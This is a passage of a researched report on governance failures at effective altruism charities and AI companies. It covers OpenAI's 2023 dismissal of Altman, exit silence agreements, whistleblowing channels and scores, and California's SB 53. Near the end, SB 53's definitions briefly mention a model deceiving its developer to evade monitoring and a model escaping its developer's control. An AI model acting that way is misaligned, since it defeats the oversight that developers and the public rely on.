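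Robinson made the fullest case against an inquiry in October 2024. He thought journalists and the courts had already uncovered most of what an investigator could find, and that people with private information had little reason to cooperate. He expected that an investigator would have to promise them anonymity, which would make the published findings too vague to restore trust. He thought sceptics would not believe an insider, and doubted that an outsider would understand the movement well enough to persuade its members. He also cited Mintz's bill, which did not include EV's staff time.

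Some of the objections to another investigation are convincing. Former FTX insiders might well refuse to talk, and a broad study of the movement's culture could be very expensive and satisfy nobody. The objections are weaker for a short list of factual questions, such as whether CEA's trustees investigated Bankman-Fried and what they decided, or who read the Slack message and whether they told CEA's communications staff. CEA, EV and members of the Slack group could answer these from their own records. An insider and an outsider could do the work together. Even if it cost as much as Mintz's investigation, that would be about 3% of the FTX settlement.

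Of the objections to an inquiry, legal risk is the hardest to assess from outside. The risk fell once EV had settled with the estate, but MacAskill still feared that talking could bring unfair lawsuits against him or others. A commenter added that if a lawsuit got far enough, the plaintiff could make people answer embarrassing questions under oath. Another, who had spent 20 years at a multinational, thought that any admission of error would make the public blame effective altruism for Bankman-Fried's crimes. The reply was that a company following the usual crisis plan would also have quickly removed everyone close to the scandal. On this view, the movement could not consistently reject those removals as unfair and then cite bad publicity as a reason to refuse an inquiry.

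The same commenter noticed that EV was under little outside pressure. An ordinary charity in a scandal has to satisfy many donors, but EV depended on only one, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's leaders belonged to the same circle and included Karnofsky, who was among the people TIME said had received warnings.

Nobody clearly had the job of commissioning an inquiry. Kagan suggested that CEA do it, or alternatively Open Philanthropy or the leaders of other organisations. Robinson, who by then ran CEA, agreed that unclear responsibility had made it hard to tell who should answer for the movement's failures, but was not convinced that CEA or EV should pay for an investigation. No inquiry of the kind Kagan asked for appears to have been published by December 2026.

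## Boards that can dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI in 2023

EV's trustees used their full legal control of two charities to close them down. OpenAI's directors had similar control over one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

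### A board without shareholders

OpenAI's founders wanted more money than donors would give, so in 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. Unlike shareholders in most companies, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors. These investors included Microsoft, which put in $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

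When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer testified that such a board oversees the people who manage the organisation. He said one of its main jobs is to choose and assess the chief executive, whom it may dismiss for not advancing the mission. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence was fairly standard. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". She added that the structure only worked if managers kept the board informed.

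By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. Brockman also chaired the board. The independent directors were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of EV UK.

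### What the executives told the board

The complaints came from people who worked closely with Altman. In September 2022 the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, wrote a list of criticisms, apparently for Altman himself, saying that constant panic and shifting priorities were causing chaos. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before the dismissal. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had waited until a series of departures from the board left a majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman.

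The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

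The directors had their own grievances. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that they also believed Altman had misled them about safety processes and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

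One allegation bears directly on safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. But she also described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related", which makes it less likely that she was warning OpenAI's directors about dangerous technology.

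### Five days in November

Four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and announced it the next day. Their statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). The statement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. They had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023).

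Murati became interim chief executive. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported from a transcript that employees at a hurried staff meeting asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". McCauley later testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an evil coup.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement of a nonprofit director's duty, because OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, not to keep itself in business, but people worried about their jobs were bound to take it badly.

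The directors also held a call with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was unhappy with the idea and remembers the other directors being much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday, 19 November, Murati was trying to rehire Altman. The board replaced her as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and repeated that Altman's "lack of transparency" had kept it from supervising the company. That night Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. She answered, "Sam this is very bad." Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

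Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. He later testified that without his change of sides "the company would be destroyed", Calcalist reported. The board gave in on 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on.

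### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of these events. OpenAI (2023) announced that December that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs.

The summary favours each side on some points:

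- The old board acted within its discretion, and its public statement accurately gave its reasons.
- Its decision did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors.
- It acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary attributes the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" without explaining what caused the breakdown. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but readers cannot learn from the summary whether the directors were right. The old board's "deliberative review process" is also hard to reconcile with the finding that there was no full inquiry.

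OpenAI did not publish the evidence or a full report. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024). EV disclosed less than this about its Mintz inquiry. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and finding him unfit would have undone that deal and risked a second walkout. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the review to judge it.

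WilmerHale's finding on safety looks weaker after the trial. Sutskever's memo had a section on the skipped safety review, and Murati swore that Altman's account of it was untrue. WilmerHale may have meant that the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous. But a chief executive who misstates what the lawyers have approved is a safety problem for a board whose job is to supervise safety. Assuming Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, Schizer said at trial that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

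The committee unanimously backed Altman, who rejoined the board along with three new outside directors. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, and created a board committee on the mission. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

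### Musk v. OpenAI

The dismissed directors said little in public for months. In May 2024, when OpenAI's restrictive exit contracts also came to light, Toner began to describe what the board had known. She and McCauley also argued in The Economist that nobody could trust an AI company to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. Most of the detail came out only because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company that year. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

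The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of both men and the end of the for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Altman had lied to his board.

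The testimony is still the best public evidence on the dismissal, because the witnesses risked prosecution for perjury and faced questions from opposing lawyers. They also had competing interests, since Musk owned a competitor and Sutskever and Murati had each left to found one. But Sutskever had strong financial reasons to soften his account. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his estimate that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He still repeated the accusation that Altman had lied. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's separate statement that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Altman testified that he is honest and trustworthy, and rejected the witnesses'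 account of him.

Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, its nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. It still controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Taylor chairs both, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he supervises a company board that he also leads. A lawyer for Microsoft told the jury that the foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion. The stake could pay for a great deal of charity, but the foundation would lose a fortune if it provoked another crisis. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dismissal and thought the new directors were pressing harder for returns to investors.

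### Why the legal power failed

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own kind (quoted in California Insider). OpenAI's lawyer had him clarify that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and chosen its successors. The directors reversed their own decision, without being legally overruled, because they could not run OpenAI without its staff.

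Microsoft's offer made exit, in Hirschman's sense, very easy for OpenAI's staff and let them leave as a group. Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale would have been worth little if the company collapsed. This motive is hard to separate from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Sutskever testified under oath that he had not been worried about his shares.

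OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Investors who had no vote could therefore put more pressure on the directors than most shareholders can, by hiring away the staff and leaving the nonprofit in charge of very little.

The board made all this worse by not explaining itself. Employees had a vague sentence about candour to weigh against a chief executive many of them liked and a company that was doing extremely well. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she did not tell her team that her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati and Sutskever, who both signed a letter against them within three days of the dismissal.

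### The case against the directors

Many people concluded instead that the board had enough power but was incompetent. Sutskever's deposition strongly supports this view. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo named several people who could confirm or correct its claims, but he had not spoken to them and could not recall any director suggesting that he do so. He took Murati's word for most of the memo's claims. For instance, the memo claimed that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. He said the experience taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

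Critics can also point to conflicts of interest. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. A few weeks after the article appeared, she and her colleagues were discussing a merger with Anthropic. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about possible connections to Anthropic, including Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. No evidence shows that Anthropic had any part in the dismissal, and the merger proposal came after it. But the talks still gave employees a reason to distrust the board.

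The directors' secrecy beforehand is easier to defend. Ben Pace had similar reasons for not warning Nonlinear early, and a chief executive has far more ways to interfere with an inquiry than the founders of a small charity. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have questioned the memo's witnesses in confidence, or hired a law firm before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. They also needed a new chief executive who would defend the decision in public, and they had some warning that Murati might not, because she had told them she would not serve unless they could "legitimize" it.

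The board's complaints could be true even though its procedure was bad. Two senior executives stood by the core of them under oath more than two years later. If the board had documented a few examples and shown them to staff on the first day, some employees might have hesitated to sign the open letter, though Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

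Anthropic announced the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before Altman's dismissal. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors but, unlike OpenAI's old board, do not supervise the chief executive directly. To remove Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade those directors or replace them. This extra step protects Anthropic from a sudden decision by four people, but it also gives anyone opposed to a dismissal more time to organise.

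OpenAI's independent directors, like Anthropic's trustees, had no shares in the company they oversaw, but this safeguard did not prevent the events of 2023. Amodei also has a stronger legal position than Altman had. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they could do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave.

The trust's publicly announced appointments to the board include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both were uncontroversial, and Anthropic's managers welcomed them. The appointments show that the trust can fill seats, but give little idea of what would happen if it wanted a director whom Amodei opposed.

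The trustees would also need good information, and some of them have come from effective altruism circles. One of the first five was Zachary Robinson, who then ran EV's American charity. A trustee with those ties may hear things from staff that a stranger would not, but may find it harder to act against people they know. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to announce promptly that its chief executive had gone, but not why. Its employees also have shares to protect, and competitors would be as eager to hire them as Microsoft was to hire OpenAI's.

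## Silence agreements and internal reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI's directors learned of the complaints about Altman mainly from two executives. Less senior staff had no reliable way to reach a director. OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Until May 2024, people who resigned and then criticised the company risked losing very valuable equity.

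### OpenAI's exit papers

Technology companies pay staff partly in equity that vests over several years, and employees normally keep it once it has vested. Under OpenAI's separation letter, however, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity units.

Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's release of claims, usually a promise not to sue, also required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

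Keeping the agreements secret did as much harm as the ban on criticism. When a former employee didn't criticise OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether that person was content or bound by contract. People who had signed could not warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving. Leverage Research had also asked departing staff not to speak badly of it, but it could not threaten them with a comparable financial loss.

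Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign the silence agreement, although he expected to lose equity that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had confidentiality duties from when he joined, but he was free to tell people that he had refused, and Piper's reporting followed.

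Her second article drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days before the termination papers expired to understand a complicated contract and decide whether to risk millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

In *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Getahun reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and these gave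 OpenAI sweeping powers over it, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know about the clause. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he knew what they said, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. His other defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, is weaker than it sounds, because the threat still worked on everyone who signed and kept quiet.

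OpenAI first promised not to cancel the equity of people who refused to sign, which did not help those who had already signed. Within days it also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard papers and released former staff from it, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it still had such mutual agreements in specific cases. These are most likely with senior people, who tend to know the most.

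### Regulators, Anthropic and Meta

People released from a ban on criticism are still bound by confidentiality. In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They feared that staff would need OpenAI's permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. They also complained that staff had to give up the rewards the SEC pays to successful informants. These allegations were legally more serious than the one about criticism, because US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to a regulator. A few months later it published its whistleblowing policy.

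The same month, Anthropic admitted to having silence agreements of its own. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone had written on LessWrong that he was confident Anthropic had asked some staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that some people who left with severance pay had signed non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic was removing these terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention it.

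Anthropic's agreements were milder than OpenAI's because they put severance at risk, which is extra money, rather than vested equity, which employees had already earned. But Anthropic had staff who left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company publicly corrected the practice only after an outsider raised it.

Meta still enforces a silence agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that her lawyer says he is also barred from promoting the book.

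### A concern inside the company

After the exit papers came to light, current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which called for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and outside experts. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal reporting policy, which was three pages long. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, weeks before a Californian law began to require large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI replaced its policy with a 13-page version in January 2026.

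Anthropic's published reporting policy covers little beyond suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the safeguards that increasingly capable models need. A researcher could use it, for example, if they thought that managers had released a model without running a test publicly promised in the RSP. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that outsiders cannot read, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin nonprofit that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026), which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone.

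At OpenAI, the researcher's reporting channel depends on whether the managers skipped the test on purpose. The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January separates "Misconduct", which includes intentional breaches of an AI safety policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", such as failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP. The researcher may not know whether the breach was intentional, but that determines whether OpenAI will formally investigate.

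OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for EU countries, so it is unclear whether the policy covers someone who quits in San Francisco to speak freely. Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and directors, but AIWI thinks research partners and outside testers can use the channel too.

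Anthropic and OpenAI both let people report anonymously and then exchange messages with whoever handles the report. Anthropic uses NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reporters can open its link on a personal device, and they receive a password for logging in again. OpenAI promises that it has no access to data that could identify someone who uses its Integrity Line. These precautions offer less protection when the details of a report could identify the reporter, as when it describes a meeting that only three people attended.

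### Who investigates

At Anthropic, reports of possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When the reporting policy came out, this was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. He knew the subject very well, but he was also responsible for Anthropic's compliance with the RSP, so a reported breach might reflect on his own work. Under that version of the reporting policy, reports about him went to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and another co-founder. Anthropic says its 2026 revision added more channels.

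AIWI and Transformer both criticised OpenAI's first policy for relying heavily on the company's legal department. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, warns insiders that company lawyers must act for the company and have no duty to pass a complaint to the government. A lawyer who hears that managers skipped a test may later have to defend those managers. In-house lawyers know what the law requires and can tell an executive to stop, but they do not represent the person making the report.

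Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the Compliance team handles internal reports. For misconduct, an investigator with no conflict of interest collects documents, interviews people and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. For a safety concern, Compliance carries out a review that OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". It consults subject experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, Compliance may close the matter as a business or policy decision. It can also take the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

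The approach has some logic, since researchers disagree honestly about risk and a compliance officer can't settle whether a model is safe enough. But a process that mainly checks whether the right people took part is a poor way to catch bad decisions by those people. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also found it unclear whether the experts come from outside the company and how far Compliance is independent of the lawyers and executives. AIWI adds that OpenAI does not rule out using legal privilege to keep its discussions of a report secret. EV cited the same privilege when it withheld Mintz's findings about FTX.

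### Deadlines, appeals and going outside

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. In cases such as harassment and retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns and promises only to give notice when the review is over. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for deadlines.

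Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a formal appeal if our researcher disagrees with the result. OpenAI's Compliance team may take a concern to the board's safety committee, but the policy does not give the researcher a right to require this. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, yet its published examples of whom to contact include neither. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been entitled to regular briefings about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since April 2026. The briefings give the trustees more information, but they are not the same as hearing from the person whose complaint managers rejected.

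Both companies say that staff may go to regulators. OpenAI's policy explicitly allows them to do so without telling the company first, and links to the California attorney general's hotline. But OpenAI lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, and mentions protection for public disclosures only in the EU appendix, for limited cases such as an imminent danger to the public. In its answer to a survey question about outside disclosures, including those to journalists, OpenAI claimed "full" protection, but its explanatory note referred only to government agencies. A researcher who relied on the survey answer and spoke to a reporter could be in serious trouble.

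The other developers publish much less. Google publishes a code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but not the policies behind it. In 2025 it told the institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, reaches an outcome within 90 and lets people go to regulators if it misses a deadline. As described, these terms are better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but outsiders can't verify them. Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct without publishing it. xAI and the French company Mistral say they have protections but have published no policy, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have disclosed nothing. Alibaba's code of ethics contains a brief promise. In a 2025 campaign, AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, and one, which AIWI declined to name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

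### The scores

The Future of Life Institute has scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies twice. Its staff rate 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international whistleblowing standards and some questions specific to AI. They use public documents and the companies' survey answers, and give 0 where they find no information. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, quality control and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so each of the four AI safety items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels.

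| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published its RSP reporting policy, then revised it |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Rewrote its policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Reported no changes |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Answered the survey for these scores |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Did not answer the new survey |

The table shows how much companies disclose better than it shows how well they protect people who report concerns. Google had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's November ratings without publishing its policy. Its score then rose by 0.7 after it reported that nothing had changed, so at least part of the rise must come from different marking. Meta's average for the AI items rose from 0 to 8, although it was still developing its procedure for reports about catastrophic risk. In the July edition, Mistral and Alibaba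 scored 0.5 and the other two Chinese companies scored 0.

Some of the marks also look wrong. In July the institute cut OpenAI's mark for anonymous two-way communication from 10 to 0, even though OpenAI's new policy describes it. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic, so the ranking of the top three means very little.

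In July none of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its reporting system works, for having an outsider certify it, or for watching for retaliation during the year after a case. OpenAI checks for retaliation after 30 to 45 days, which is better than nothing, but a manager can easily wait two months before giving someone a bad review.

AIWI sent OpenAI detailed recommendations on the company's 2024 policy. Its analysis drew on the EU's whistleblowing directive and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and whistleblowing scholars, a labour lawyer and support groups reviewed it. In AIWI's preliminary judgement, the 2026 version at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused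 the changes.

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, but the institute later ranked Anthropic slightly higher. AIWI compared public documents, while the institute also counted survey answers, so they were measuring different things. Their assessments are also not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data in its review of OpenAI.

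### Whether people trust the channels

Because a company can adopt an excellent policy and ignore it, AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, what they do about them, and how many of the people who made reports later left the company. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing. No leading AI company regularly publishes such statistics, though Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system and once shared some information about the system's use with METR, an outside evaluator, during a review.

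Such numbers would need careful interpretation. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be too frightened to report them. A rising number could be a good sign. AIWI cites another study, of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which linked more reports to fewer government fines and lawsuits.

AIWI also runs an anonymous survey of people who work in AI, developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's procedures. Another expected using the official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. In separate interviews, AIWI found that many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their employer's system. One said managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on whistleblowing.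 These findings are good evidence of how a channel can fail, but they don't establish how common such failures are, because AIWI has not given response rates or percentages with them and people with grievances may be more likely to take part.

Statistics on retaliation are hard to apply too. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first complained internally, and urges caution on that basis. It also reports that three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had tried internal channels first. If most whistleblowers complain internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so as well. The gap between 75% and 95% may still reflect a real danger, but the size of that danger can't be calculated from these figures because they describe different groups.

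A ban on retaliation also cannot settle why someone lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denied. Managers would give a reason other than the criticism whether or not they were punishing a critic, so the stated reason cannot show whether a dismissal was retaliation.

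AIWI reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public, including that of the Google researcher Timnit Gebru. It found that all six people tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. Cases usually become public because the internal route has failed, so these six are weak evidence of how often it works. They do suggest that the companies could have acted on the complaints earlier, when only their own staff knew about them.

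## Whistleblower laws and what they cover

AI companies' own policies ban retaliation, but each company decides whether it has followed its policy, whereas a whistleblower law lets a court decide whether the company retaliated. Most of these laws, however, protect people who report illegal conduct, and a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law.

### Dangerous but legal

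For staff of the large Californian AI companies, the main general protection is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can fix the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the suspicion. The section does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

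The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that government employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger, while private-sector workers have separate protections for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception.

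*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get round, misstates the test results in public and ignores the danger. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it very uncertain whether such a company would have broken any law. An employee fired for telling a government agency might therefore have had no legal claim.

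Legislators can fill this gap by protecting people who report dangers or by outlawing more of the dangerous conduct so that existing protections apply, and California did some of both.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

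SB 53's special whistleblower protection is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Covered employees may report a violation of the law's safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

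The threshold for catastrophe is high. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
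- escaping the control of its developer or user

The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, far below the financial threshold. The hypothetical employee might do better to report the misstated test results, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and forbids large developers from misstating whether they have followed their frameworks.

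Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports and must remind covered employees of their rights.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter every month, which is more than OpenAI commits to for safety concerns in its published policy. They must also show the reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report need not be shown it. OpenAI's directors had no guarantee in 2023 that they would see such reports.

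Under SB 53, an employee who goes to court has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. Employees who win can recover their legal fees, but the law offers no reward for reporting.

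From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports received from covered employees. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general can share them with legislators and other authorities. The annual totals will provide a first official count of reports, but will not show how well investigators handled any particular case.

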